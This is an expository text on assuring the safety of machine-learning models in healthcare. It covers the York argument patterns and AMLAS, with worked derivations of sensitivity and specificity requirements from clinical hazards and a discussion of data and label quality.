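In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues changed the top claim to state that the learned model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating environment. Safety engineers derive these testable requirements from the hazards of the whole clinical system. The requirements replace the benchmark as a context element, so a figure such as a minimum sensitivity has to trace back to a way patients could be harmed.

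The change affects which evidence matters for the retinal system. A hazard analysis would probably identify the risk of the system assigning an urgent patient to observation only, and lead to a requirement that limits how often this happens. The relevant evidence is then the system's results for the 252 urgent patients in the test set, rather than its overall error rate of 5.5%. The system assigned none of the 252 to observation only, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. Whether 1.2% is tolerable depends on how many urgent patients the clinic sees and whether anyone checks the system's recommendations.

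The revision also adds a sixth ACP, on the verification evidence. The 2019 version had an ACP for the test data but not for the results, although a badly run test is unreliable even with good data. Picardi and colleagues want an assurance team, separate from the developers, to test the model on verification data that the developers have not seen, and to write a report that justifies the choice of tests. Their diagram doesn't quite match this process, because it has context elements only for development data and test data, whereas the process involves training data, the developers' own test data and the assurance team's verification data. Anyone using the pattern has to decide where the argument for the verification data belongs.

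In 2019 the York group had only briefly discussed what goes into a confidence argument. The 2020 paper provides a single template for all of them. The author lists the properties that the item should have, which the paper calls desiderata, and claims that the item has each one. Under each property, the author names the activities that secured it and cites evidence from them. The properties for data, models and verification come from an earlier survey by members of the group:

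| Item | Desired properties |
|---|---|
| ML safety requirements | True to the intent of the system's safety requirements, complete, unambiguous |
| Data | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
| Learned model | Performant, robust, interpretable |
| Verification | Comprehensive, relevant to the context, comprehensible |

The survey also listed reusability for models, which Picardi and colleagues set aside as less relevant to safety.

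Their worked example is the argument for the model. The claim that the model is "robust", meaning that it copes with variations it will meet in practice, rests on three others: the training process made the model robust enough, altered copies of the training examples improved its robustness, and the developers have identified real situations in which it is not robust. In the retinal study, De Fauw and colleagues trained on altered copies, stretching and distorting the scans and changing their brightness. But they published no comparison with a system trained without the altered copies, so the claim that the alterations helped has no direct support. The original model's failure on the Spectralis scanner, however, is a clear example of a situation in which it was not robust.

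An argument built on activities has a weakness, because people can carry out an activity without achieving its purpose. The paper's own example of showing that data are complete has this weakness. It requires developers to gather scans from all four models of MRI machine in use in UK hospitals, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. One scan from each model would satisfy that, so the evidence means little unless the requirement also sets a minimum number of scans per model.

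The template also has two ACPs of its own, so a confidence argument can require further confidence arguments. Neither the paper nor the template gives guidance on when the remaining doubts are small enough for an author to stop.

The largest structural change is that Picardi and colleagues add a system-level claim above the old top claim. It states that the component's contribution to the safety of the whole system is acceptably managed. Four claims support it. The first is that the learned model satisfies its ML safety requirements, which is the old argument in revised form. The second is that the developers and the hospital integrate the component safely into the wider system. The third and fourth are that monitoring and the management of updates each keep the component's contribution to safety acceptable during use. The optometry trial shows why integration needs its own claim. The retinal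 system could not process images from about half the participants, and no amount of evidence about the accuracy of its referrals would have revealed this.

Alongside the patterns, the paper describes a five-stage process for producing the evidence: requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Development and assurance activities run in parallel, preferably with different people doing each, and the team can return to an earlier stage. The group based the process on existing practice, which they discussed with experts in organisations that develop learned models for safety-related tasks. They described deriving ML safety requirements as an open challenge and deployment as an area for further research, and they were still evaluating the process.

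### AMLAS

In February 2021, most of the same people published the first version of Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It adds a scoping stage before the five stages from 2020 and replaces the single template for confidence arguments with a separate argument pattern for each stage. Despite the name, it also applies to models that advise clinicians, and several of its examples come from cancer screening. Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. The table lists the six stages and their main claims from the journal version, with the corresponding parts of the earlier patterns.

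| AMLAS stage | Main claim of its argument pattern | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | The component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Operating environment (2019) |
| 2. Requirements | Development of the model satisfies those requirements, by way of valid ML safety requirements | Benchmark (2019), ML safety requirements (2020) |
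| 3. Data management | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | Development data and test data (2019) |
| 4. Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Model (2019) |
| 5. Model verification | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement | Verification evidence (2020) |
| 6. Model deployment | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements once it is part of the system | Integration, monitoring and updates (2020) |

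The six patterns form one argument. The claim from scoping splits into a part about development and a part about deployment. The development part leads to the ML safety requirements, each of which leads to its own verification argument. The arguments for the data and the model join at assurance claim points (ACPs), much as they did in 2019. Every document also has a letter, so that anyone filling in a placeholder can see which activity should have produced the content. For example, the description of the operating environment is artefact B throughout.

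Both versions require teams to return to earlier activities when something fails. If verification shows that a model misses its target under certain conditions, the team may have to gather more data or reconsider the requirement. The journal version has 18 activities, up from 17 in the 2021 guidance, because it replaces the single deployment activity for integrating the model with two. In the first, teams record assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs. In the second, they check that the deployment platform matches those assumptions, and then the integration tests follow.

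AMLAS still depends on work outside it. Its scoping pattern assumes, in A1.1, that the system safety process has identified the right safety requirements for the component. This assumption sits at the top of the argument, so everything below depends on it. If the hazard analysis for a retinal clinic overlooked patients with two diseases at once, a team could complete all six stages correctly and still have an unsafe system. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues note that the full argument for A1.1 belongs in the safety case for the overall system. The York group made a similar choice in 2019, leaving the operating environment and the benchmark to a wider case, though the dependence is more explicit in AMLAS.

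AMLAS is less demanding than the earlier patterns about confidence arguments for context elements. In 2020 Picardi and colleagues wrote that the ACPs on these elements were crucial and that the case would lack clarity and completeness without them. The journal version says only that it may be appropriate to provide a confidence argument for the environment description and the other context elements of the scoping stage, and it omits these arguments from the diagram to keep it clear. Anyone who follows the diagram literally could leave the description of the clinic unsupported.

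AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. That covers most diagnostic models, including the retinal system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts the six stages to models that learn by trial and error, with an autonomous vehicle as its example.

### Experience with AMLAS in healthcare

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page lists three published applications: a satellite system that detects wildfires, an emergency braking system for cars, and the AI Clinician, which recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. None is a diagnostic model for medical images. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were a significant challenge for the sepsis team because so much about the condition and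 its treatment is uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together before they could write any requirement for the model.

The most direct evidence about AMLAS in healthcare companies comes from Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. They held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers and went through the method stage by stage. One company's model acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned hospital care.

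Both companies accepted the approach and already did much of it, including keeping some data back for testing. They differed from it mainly in the links between steps. Each judged safety by performance figures without tracing them to hazards in the wider clinical system. Neither set safety requirements for its data, and neither logged modelling decisions as part of its safety process. The argument patterns require more than ordinary good engineering in these areas, so the review suggests that the patterns would change what such companies do.

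The workshops are weaker evidence that the changes would make patients safer. Laher and colleagues acknowledge that two manufacturers are a small sample. The authors worked for NHS Digital, York and two health-technology companies, and one of them, Habli, had helped write AMLAS. Some of the questions were leading, such as whether the AMLAS approach to verification was sensible. The workshops also did not test the patterns by having either company write a complete safety case.

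The participants nevertheless wanted the method to state where clinicians should take part and to require checks on patient groups that a model might disadvantage. One company warned that separate verification data could be hard to obtain. Laher and colleagues concluded that monitoring and modification needed stages of their own, and that AMLAS should give the hospital an explicit role in deployment. The NHS has since published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, for manufacturers to read alongside AMLAS. The 2025 journal version still has six stages, but its deployment pattern includes a claim that somebody will manage any violation of the deployment assumptions throughout the component's life.

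Workshop participants could not agree which of the four desired data properties should cover a gradual change in the patients or scans that a model receives. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed as open the broader problem of how to justify, on safety grounds, the properties that AMLAS requires of data.

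## From clinical hazards to requirements on the model

The first two stages of AMLAS start from the ways a care pathway could harm a patient and end with testable requirements on the model.

### Why accuracy is not yet a safety claim

An accuracy figure gives every error the same weight, as in the retinal study, so the more accurate of two options can be less safe. *Big data, machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a guide for neurologists, gives the example of an algorithm that is right 99% of the time but makes fatal errors, compared with clinicians who are right 96% of the time but make harmless ones.

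An error rate that looks poor can also be fairly harmless. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, studied IGUANA, a model that sorts slides of bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal so that a hospital could report the normal ones automatically. On 5,054 slides from 2,080 NHS patients, it had an AUC of 0.98 but passed 220 abnormal slides as normal, which affected 7.9% of patients. Pathologists and other clinicians then assessed how each miss would have affected the patient. They could do this fully in 129 cases, where IGUANA had examined every bowel sample from the same procedure. The patient would have suffered no harm in 114 of these cases (88.4%), minimal harm in ten, minor harm in three, moderate harm in one and major harm in one.

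Most of the protection came from the care pathway. Often another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease, or the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. When the reviewers assumed that each missed slide was the patient's only one, they judged that 57% of the misses would have caused some harm. Part of that difference comes from counting slides instead of patients, but the same errors are clearly much more dangerous in a clinic that takes one biopsy per patient than in one that takes six.

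Researchers still sometimes label a performance figure as safety. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, an evaluation in NHS Wales, reports a simulated "triage safety rate" of 100% because the system flagged all 40 cancers, but this figure is the system's sensitivity for cancer. With only 40 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level. The figure also leaves out any patients who would wait longer because others had moved ahead of them.

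### Stage 1: from the hazard to the component

*Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* (Harrison, Maple and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard risk management terms for the steps between an error and an injury. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If a model puts a scan that shows a brain haemorrhage in the routine queue, the hazardous situation is that the patient waits untreated, and harm follows if nobody notices in time.

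*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists six existing techniques for finding such hazards and suggests that a team may need more than one. One of them, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), applies the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect to each flow of information. For a model that flags urgent scans, omission is an urgent scan with no flag, and commission is a flag on a non-urgent scan. Sensitivity and specificity cover only these two guidewords. A late flag might arrive after the patient has gone home, and an incorrect flag might be on the wrong patient's record.

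Much can also go wrong outside the model. *From Silos to Systems (2024)* applies another technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The analysis found twelve unsafe actions. Some are actions of the warning system, which can miss a high risk, raise a false alarm, warn too late or warn so often that doctors stop responding. Others are actions of the doctors, who might order a blood test too late because they relied on the algorithm, or treat a baby who has no infection.

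Engineers are unlikely to find every hazard by themselves. The NHS guidance recommends involving healthcare professionals before AMLAS begins, because an overlooked hazard affects every later stage. It also advises teams to draw the clinical pathway, for instance as a flow chart, to see where each component has an influence and who is responsible for it.

The team then writes system safety requirements and allocates a share of them to the component. In the 2021 AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues write each allocated requirement without machine-learning metrics, describing what the component must contribute whatever technology the developers use. The allocation has to account for backup from other parts of the system, which can reduce what the model has to achieve, and for people who check the model's output. It also has to account for known human weaknesses, such as accepting a computer's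 answer too readily.

A team can also write requirements that constrain the system's behaviour so that safety depends less on staff reacting at the right moment. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, which analyses a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays.

### Stage 2: a worked example

In the second stage, the team turns the allocated requirement into ML safety requirements, which can be numerical. In an invented example, an imaging service reads 20,000 scans a year, 1,000 (5%) of them urgent. A model flags scans for immediate reading and sends the rest to the routine queue. The service's clinicians decide they can tolerate five harmful delays a year, and for simplicity they count every urgent scan that stays in the routine queue as a harmful delay.

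Staff also look briefly at the scans the model has not flagged. If they catch 75% of the urgent scans the model misses, one miss in four becomes a harmful delay. The model may therefore miss 20 urgent scans a year, because a quarter of 20 is five. Missing 20 of 1,000 means finding 980, so sensitivity must be at least 98%. In general:

minimum sensitivity = 1 − tolerated harmful delays / (urgent scans × share of misses that staff do not catch)

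| Share of the model's misses that staff catch | Misses allowed per year | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 99% |
| 75% | 20 | 98% |
| 90% | 50 | 95% |

The requirement on the model depends heavily on the share of its missed urgent scans that staff find. The 75% figure must apply to these scans, which may be the hardest ones. Staff who find 75% of all urgent scans when working alone could find a far smaller share of these, or could look less carefully once they are used to the model. A safety case that uses the 98% figure needs evidence from staff working with the model. Until it has that evidence, 99% is easier to defend.

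The other inputs can change too. If the share of urgent scans rises from 5% to 8%, there are 1,600 urgent scans a year, and a model with 98% sensitivity misses 32 of them. Staff catch 24, and the other eight patients suffer a harmful delay, even though the model's sensitivity hasn't changed. The description of the operating environment therefore needs to include the number of urgent cases, and somebody has to monitor that number.

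The clinicians must also say whether five is an average or a limit. The number varies by chance from year to year, and with an average of five, roughly four years in ten would have more than five harmful delays. To stay within five in 95% of years, the average would have to be about 2.6. With the same 75% check, this again raises the required sensitivity to about 99%. Testing whether a model reaches such a figure requires many urgent scans, so the choice also affects how much test data is needed.

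Clinicians have not usually had to put a number on tolerable risk. Hawkins and colleagues note that society has often left an accountable professional to judge, case by case, what risk is tolerable. When a model takes over part of the decision, its developers and the clinicians have to make that judgment in advance.

### The opposing requirement on false alarms

A model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every scan. Rasmus Arvidsson, a Swedish general practitioner who studies medical AI, made this point in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*: "just make it say that everyone is sick". Flagging every scan leaves urgent patients waiting as long as they would without the model, so a limit on false alarms is also a safety requirement.

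Suppose the radiologists in the example can read eight flagged scans a day quickly enough, or 2,920 a year. At 98% sensitivity, 980 of these will be urgent, so the other 1,940 can be false alarms. That is about 10% of the 19,000 scans that are not urgent, so specificity must be at least 90%. Two in three flagged scans would still be false alarms, which the clinicians might consider too many if they expect colleagues to lose patience.

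One threshold has to satisfy both requirements, and existing models may not be able to do this. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a systematic review of triage models for four urgent conditions, in which average sensitivity and specificity were both above 80%. The chest X-ray model in Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues' *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020) detected 82% of collapsed lungs with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but detecting 95% raised that rate to 20%. Those results come from different tasks, but they suggest that the 98% and 90% requirements are hard to meet together.

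If no model meets both requirements, the service could give radiologists more time for flagged scans, or make the human check thorough enough to catch 90% of misses, which would lower the required sensitivity to 95%. It could not lower the 98% just because the model fell short, since the calculated number of harmful delays would then exceed five, and someone with clinical responsibility would have to accept them.

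### Performance, robustness and the argument

AMLAS requires at least two types of ML safety requirement. Performance requirements set figures such as the 98% and 90%. Robustness requirements state the range of conditions in which the model must meet those figures. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for differences between patients, external factors such as the limits of the imaging equipment, and known ways the technology fails.

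An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group, as in the earlier X-ray example. A model that found 891 of 900 urgent cases at the service's main hospital but only 89 of 100 in its mobile unit would still have an overall sensitivity of exactly 98%. The service could require 98% sensitivity on each type of scanner. It could also require that any scan the model cannot process go to a person at once, since unreadable images were common in the optometry trial.

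The argument pattern for this stage has two main branches. One claims that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements, and the later stages supply the evidence for this claim. The other claims that those requirements are a valid development of the requirements allocated to the component. A justification element, J2.1, explains how the team translated the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements. The imaging service would record its calculation and the source of the 75% there. J2.1 must also identify any allocated requirement that testing the model alone cannot verify, such as a time limit, since speed also depends on the computer and the network.

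Paterson and colleagues work through all the steps from hazard to model requirement for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They start with how many missed signs would be acceptable compared with a careful human driver. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the car has several chances to detect it. They arrive at a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, with a false detection in fewer than 1% of frames. A diagnostic model often has only one scan per patient, so it may not get a second chance.

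The car example is less convincing at the last step. Paterson and colleagues write that a single value can rarely serve as a threshold for safety, but they then combine missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, which must be at least 0.90. With a combined score, a good result on one requirement can offset a bad result on another. They ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but they don't carry out that check in the example, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. For a diagnostic model, keeping sensitivity and specificity as separate requirements makes it easier to see how each relates to patients.

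### Which benchmark?

The five tolerable delays in the example are an absolute limit on risk. Developers more often compare a model with experts or with current care, and these three benchmarks can lead to different decisions about the same model.

Suppose staff now sort the scans by hand and find 94% of the urgent ones. They miss 60 a year, and if later checks catch 75% of these, 15 patients a year suffer a harmful delay. A model that only matched the staff would leave that number at 15, three times the limit. A model with a sensitivity of 97% would miss 30, and seven or eight patients would suffer a harmful delay. This would halve the present harm but still fail the absolute requirement. If the service rejects the model for that reason and continues to sort by hand, 15 patients a year will still suffer harmful delays.

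Matching experts is the easiest benchmark to test, because researchers can give the model and the experts the same scans. It is also the weakest basis for a safety claim, because equal error rates may hide different kinds of error and the experts may see only the scan, as they first did in the retinal study. Improvement on current care is closer to what patients need, but requires good records of how often care now goes wrong, which many services lack. An absolute limit doesn't need that comparison, but somebody has to choose the number and defend it.

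Surveys suggest that many people would not be satisfied with medical AI that only matches clinicians. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. One case described a nurse who correctly refers 84 of 100 patients with chest pain who have a true emergency. Physicians wanted an AI system to refer at least 95, and the general public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of 100 patients who do not need it, and both groups wanted the system to reduce this to 50. Changing the referral threshold cannot reduce both misses and false alarms, so both groups were asking for a system that distinguishes emergencies from other cases better than the nurse does.

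Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a smaller survey, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, staff in a radiology department also accepted a lower error rate from AI (6.8%) than from people (11.3%). These answers can help a service set its limit, but they cannot replace the hazard analysis. No finite test can show a sensitivity of 100%, so if the public insists on it, the service may have to keep relying on the nurse, whose sensitivity is 84%.

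The most defensible approach for the imaging service is probably to require both an improvement on current care and an absolute limit on risk, and to decide before testing what happens if a model meets only the first. If the service then accepts the model with 97% sensitivity, its safety case should claim that the model reduces harm, not that the risk is within the original limit, and should give evidence for the present figure of 15.

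### Checking the requirements

Requirements can be precise and still be wrong, so under AMLAS the team validates them before relying on them. Hawkins and colleagues name two common methods. In a review, domain experts judge whether a component that met the requirements would make the system safe. In a simulation, the team builds a system that meets the requirements and observes how it behaves in a range of scenarios.

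Clinicians reviewing the imaging example could ask whether staff have time to look at 17,000 unflagged scans a year, or whether some conditions become dangerous within minutes. Simulation is better than clinician review at revealing effects that build up in a queue. The team can run a simulation before the model is finished by entering an assumed sensitivity and specificity.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a radiologist's queue with one or more triage models, each detecting a different condition. In brain imaging, patients with the target conditions waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer because flagged scans moved ahead of theirs. A requirement on sensitivity for the target condition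 cannot prevent this delay, so the service would need a separate requirement on the waiting time of all other patients.

Baltruschat and colleagues simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reading times from a university hospital in Hamburg. The table gives their results for patients with a collapsed lung, the most urgent of the eight findings they studied.

| Order of reading | Collapsed lungs missed by the model | Average time to report | Longest time to report |
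|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | No model | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| Model set for few false alarms | 18% | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| Model set for few misses | 5% | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| Model set for few false alarms, plus a maximum wait | 18% | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |

The model more than halved the average time but lengthened the longest time, because the cases it missed dropped behind the scans it flagged. Reducing the miss rate from 18% to 5% did not shorten the longest time, but a rule that moved any X-ray to the front of the queue once it had waited beyond a set limit did. This rule belongs to the worklist software, so a team that wrote requirements only for the model would not have found it.

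Baltruschat and colleagues may understate the benefit of the lower miss rate. The longest time describes a single patient among tens of thousands with a collapsed lung, and a model that misses fewer cases probably leaves fewer patients with a long wait. To check the invented requirement of five harmful delays, a simulation would have to count the patients who waited long enough for the delay to cause harm. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* still lists as an open question how to handle positive cases that a model has moved down the queue.

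### How two manufacturers set their requirements

The review by Laher and colleagues, which included three one-hour workshops for each of two manufacturers, shows how far ordinary practice is from this chain. Both companies understood that a false negative could harm a patient, but they treated the model's contribution as safe if its performance figures were acceptable.

The company whose model reads mammograms tracked sensitivity, specificity, the cancer detection rate and the rate at which women are called back for more tests at each hospital. It told the reviewers that improved performance and improved safety were difficult to separate, but that overall safety also depended on deployment and workflow. The other company, which predicts unplanned hospital care, required an AUC above 0.80 and no false negatives associated with extreme events such as death.

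The rule about extreme events is closest to an ML safety requirement because it identifies the error that matters most. The AUC target is not tied to that error, since it does not determine how many patients the model misses at the threshold in use. The same company suggested that developers explain the consequences of optimising a particular metric, which would be a useful addition to the justification in the AMLAS pattern.

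Each company's figures may well have been adequate. Laher and colleagues did not report any harm or test either product, so their review shows only that an argument was missing. Their main concern was that a general figure might not suit every type of patient. The NHS guidance that followed makes the same point about rare conditions. A model may be highly accurate on typical cases while the data contain too few examples of an unusual variant to show whether the model can recognise it. IGUANA's most serious miss was one such variant, a cancer with an uncommon cell structure.

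### Unsafe scenarios as constraints on a treatment model

A safety requirement can also affect how a model learns. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied part of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the dosing system for sepsis. The system advises on treatment and does not diagnose. It learns by reinforcement, with a reward when a patient survives for 90 days.

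Experts in sepsis helped to define four unsafe scenarios, each a clear case of too little or too much of a drug:

- leaving a patient with low blood pressure with little or no treatment
- giving the maximum dose of a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high
- giving no fluids to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably lacks fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluids to a patient who already has too much

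The team counted the unsafe decisions, those that matched one of the scenarios, in 984,269 data points from intensive-care records. It then retrained the model with 30 points subtracted from the reward for each such decision. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original model would have made 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians.

The experiment shows that penalising a hazard defined by clinicians can change a model's behaviour as intended. The change was modest because the penalty made unsafe choices less likely without ruling them out. The team set the size of the penalty by trial and error. It had no target for a tolerable number of unsafe decisions, so it used current care as the benchmark.

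The definitions also cast some doubt on the comparison. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in 54% of the data points with low blood pressure, which suggests that they often had a reason. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients may have been at the end of life, and that other decisions labelled unsafe may have been deliberate. They did not assess whether patients would have done better if clinicians had followed the model's recommendations.

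Developers of a diagnostic model could follow the same steps by defining the most harmful errors with clinicians, counting them in existing records and penalising them more heavily in training. The penalty points in the retinal study served a similar purpose, although De Fauw and colleagues applied them only after training. In either case the penalty is part of development, so developers still need a separate test to show that the model meets its requirement.

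### Requirements that resist measurement

Some properties that affect safety have no obvious metric. The NHS guidance calls them soft constraints and gives trust, interpretability and explainability as examples. People define these terms differently, and the criteria for meeting them may be largely qualitative. The guidance therefore recommends that engineers, clinicians and safety specialists agree on them during the first two stages of AMLAS and add a branch to the argument for each one that matters.

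Hawkins and colleagues include requirements such as interpretability only if they have a clear link to a safety outcome. "The model is interpretable" has no such link, but "Radiologists can recognise when the model has flagged a scan because of a metal implant" does. The service can test the second requirement by showing radiologists a set of such scans and counting how many false flags they reject. This test captures only part of what people mean by interpretability, but it covers the part needed for the safety argument.

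Trust is harder because staff who distrust the model will ignore its flags, while staff who trust it too much will stop looking at the scans it has not flagged. Guidance from the University of York includes a requirement that staff be trained in core clinical skills and in the limitations of AI, to counter over-reliance. The hospital has to meet this requirement, but the requirement also affects what the model must achieve. In the imaging example, if growing trust reduced the share of misses that staff catch from 75% to 50%, the number of urgent scans the model may miss would fall from 20 to 10.

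## Evidence about the data

A safety requirement on a model leads to requirements on its data. If the imaging service requires its model to find 98% of urgent scans on every type of scanner, the developers need urgent scans from every type, some for training and others for testing. In stage 3 of AMLAS, the team writes and justifies these data requirements, gathers the data and checks that the data meet them.

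The argument pattern for this stage keeps the two claims of the 2019 sub-pattern, that the requirements are right and that the data meet them. Hawkins and colleagues limit the first claim to the requirements making it possible to develop a safe model, because no data set can guarantee one. A justification report supports this claim, typically with expert review and statistical analysis. The second claim divides into four, one each for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. Validation results support each one, and a data generation log records how the team collected, processed and added to the data. If the data fall short of a requirement, the team has to explain why that is acceptable.

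### Relevance

Data are relevant if they resemble what the model will receive in the clinic. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of requiring every X-ray to be representative of images from the types of machine used in UK hospitals. The make and model recorded with each image would be natural evidence for this. That evidence can mislead, because an image from the right type of machine may show a patient unlike those the model will help diagnose.

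Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined four large public collections of chest X-rays that many developers use. One of them, MIMIC-CXR, contains images from intensive care at a single Boston hospital, where breathing tubes and chest drains are often visible. A model can learn to base a diagnosis on these devices instead of on the lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that relied on drains would find patients already under treatment and miss untreated ones.

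Rafferty and Rajan also trained a model to recognise which of the four collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. An assurance team could similarly train a model to distinguish the development scans from the clinic's own. If the model succeeds, the two sets differ in some way that the list of machines may not show. The difference could be harmless, but the team would know to look for it.

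Data can also lose relevance when clinicians change their definitions. *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Risk Prediction Model*, a review of models for prostate MRI, describes models trained on data from version 2.0 of PI-RADS, the scheme radiologists use to score suspicious areas of the prostate. On data from version 2.1, their AUC fell towards chance. The two data sets may have differed in other ways, but a data requirement for such a model should at least specify the PI-RADS version.

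### Completeness

Data are complete if they cover every kind of variation named in the ML safety requirements. For example, the York requirement is for scans from all four models of MRI machine, but it sets no minimum number for each model. The imaging service could instead require at least 50 urgent and 200 non-urgent scans from each model, with a table of counts as evidence.

Such a table can still hide gaps because it counts one feature at a time. For example, every scan from the oldest machine might show a patient under 40, and the team would have to count combinations of features to discover this. Four scanner models, four age bands, two sexes and five urgent conditions make 160 combinations, so 1,000 urgent scans would provide an average of about six for each, and probably none for some. Hawkins and colleagues, whose road-sign example has 16,856 combinations, accept that the data for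 most practical systems cannot cover every combination. They ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why the system is safe despite them.

A completeness requirement can also specify the wrong range. For a model that predicts life expectancy in liver failure, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the data should include at least patients with bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49. Bilirubin is a waste product that the liver clears from the blood, and these figures are roughly the normal range in micromoles per litre. Levels often rise far higher when the liver fails, yet a data set containing only people with healthy livers could meet the requirement.

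### Balance and rare diseases

Balance concerns how many examples of each class, such as each disease, the data contain. Hawkins and colleagues also apply it to characteristics of patients. They cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure that was meant for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. The imaging service could require a minimum number of training scans for each urgent condition and again use counts as evidence.

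Those counts depend on how the team defines the classes. In Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example, signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife are too rare, so the developers merge them into one class to balance the data. This may do little harm, because drivers respond to most of these signs in much the same way. Merging several rare cancers into "other" would also balance the counts, but the model could then do well on the merged class while missing the most dangerous cancer in it.

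Balancing the training data also changes what a model's scores mean. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent scans, and it correctly learns to give a score of 50% to scans that are equally typical of both groups. In a service where only 5% of scans are urgent, such a scan has a 5% chance of being urgent. The team therefore needs data with the clinic's own mix of patients to set the threshold and estimate how many false alarms staff will see.

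For some diseases, no single hospital has enough examples. Gathering scans from many hospitals is the best remedy, but it is slow. An author can instead exclude the disease from the claim, but patients who have it will still arrive and the model will still score their scans. The author then has to explain in the safety case how else the hospital will identify these patients.

### Accuracy and labels

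Accuracy covers errors in the data, including faulty measurements and wrong labels. A label requirement for the imaging service might be that two radiologists read every test scan independently and a third settles disagreements. Evidence would include the readers' training, their rate of agreement and an expert check of a random sample.

Large public data sets rarely meet that standard because software extracted most of their labels from written radiology reports. Rafferty and Rajan show one report in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia because it did not recognise the negative. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from two of these data sets, they disagreed with a substantial number.

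Even a low rate of label errors can distort a test. Suppose the imaging service tests its model on a year's 20,000 scans, of which 1,000 are urgent. The model finds 980 of the urgent scans, a true sensitivity of 98%, and has a specificity of 90%. If the readers wrongly label 1% of the 19,000 other scans as urgent, that adds 190 false "urgent" scans, of which the model flags about 19. Its measured sensitivity is then 999 out of 1,190, or 84%.

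This error would lead the service to reject a good model, but the more dangerous error is to accept a bad one. Suppose the readers overlook 50 of 1,000 urgent scans because the signs are subtle, and the model misses the same 50. If it finds 931 of the remaining 950, its measured sensitivity is 98%, but it has found only 931 of the full 1,000. It misses 69 urgent scans instead of the permitted 20, and if staff catch three-quarters of them, about 17 patients a year suffer a harmful delay instead of five. The model is likely to share the readers' errors when readers with the same training label both the development and test data.

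### When experts disagree

A simple rate of agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two readers each call 5% of scans urgent and agree on 95% of all scans. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, because most scans are not urgent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Each reader marks as urgent only half of the scans that the other does. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which uses the reading of bone marrow samples as its example, treats such statistics as a precondition for interpreting any claim about performance. An accuracy of 94% against disputed labels does not mean that the model is right about 94% of patients.

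Teams have several ways to turn disagreement into one label. A majority vote is simple, but a scan on which three readers agree gets the same label as one on which they split two to one. In adjudication, specialists discuss each case until they reach a consensus. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) uses this method for its most careful test set. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers replaced the majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels adjudicated by the same three. Part of the model's earlier error rate therefore came from the labels.

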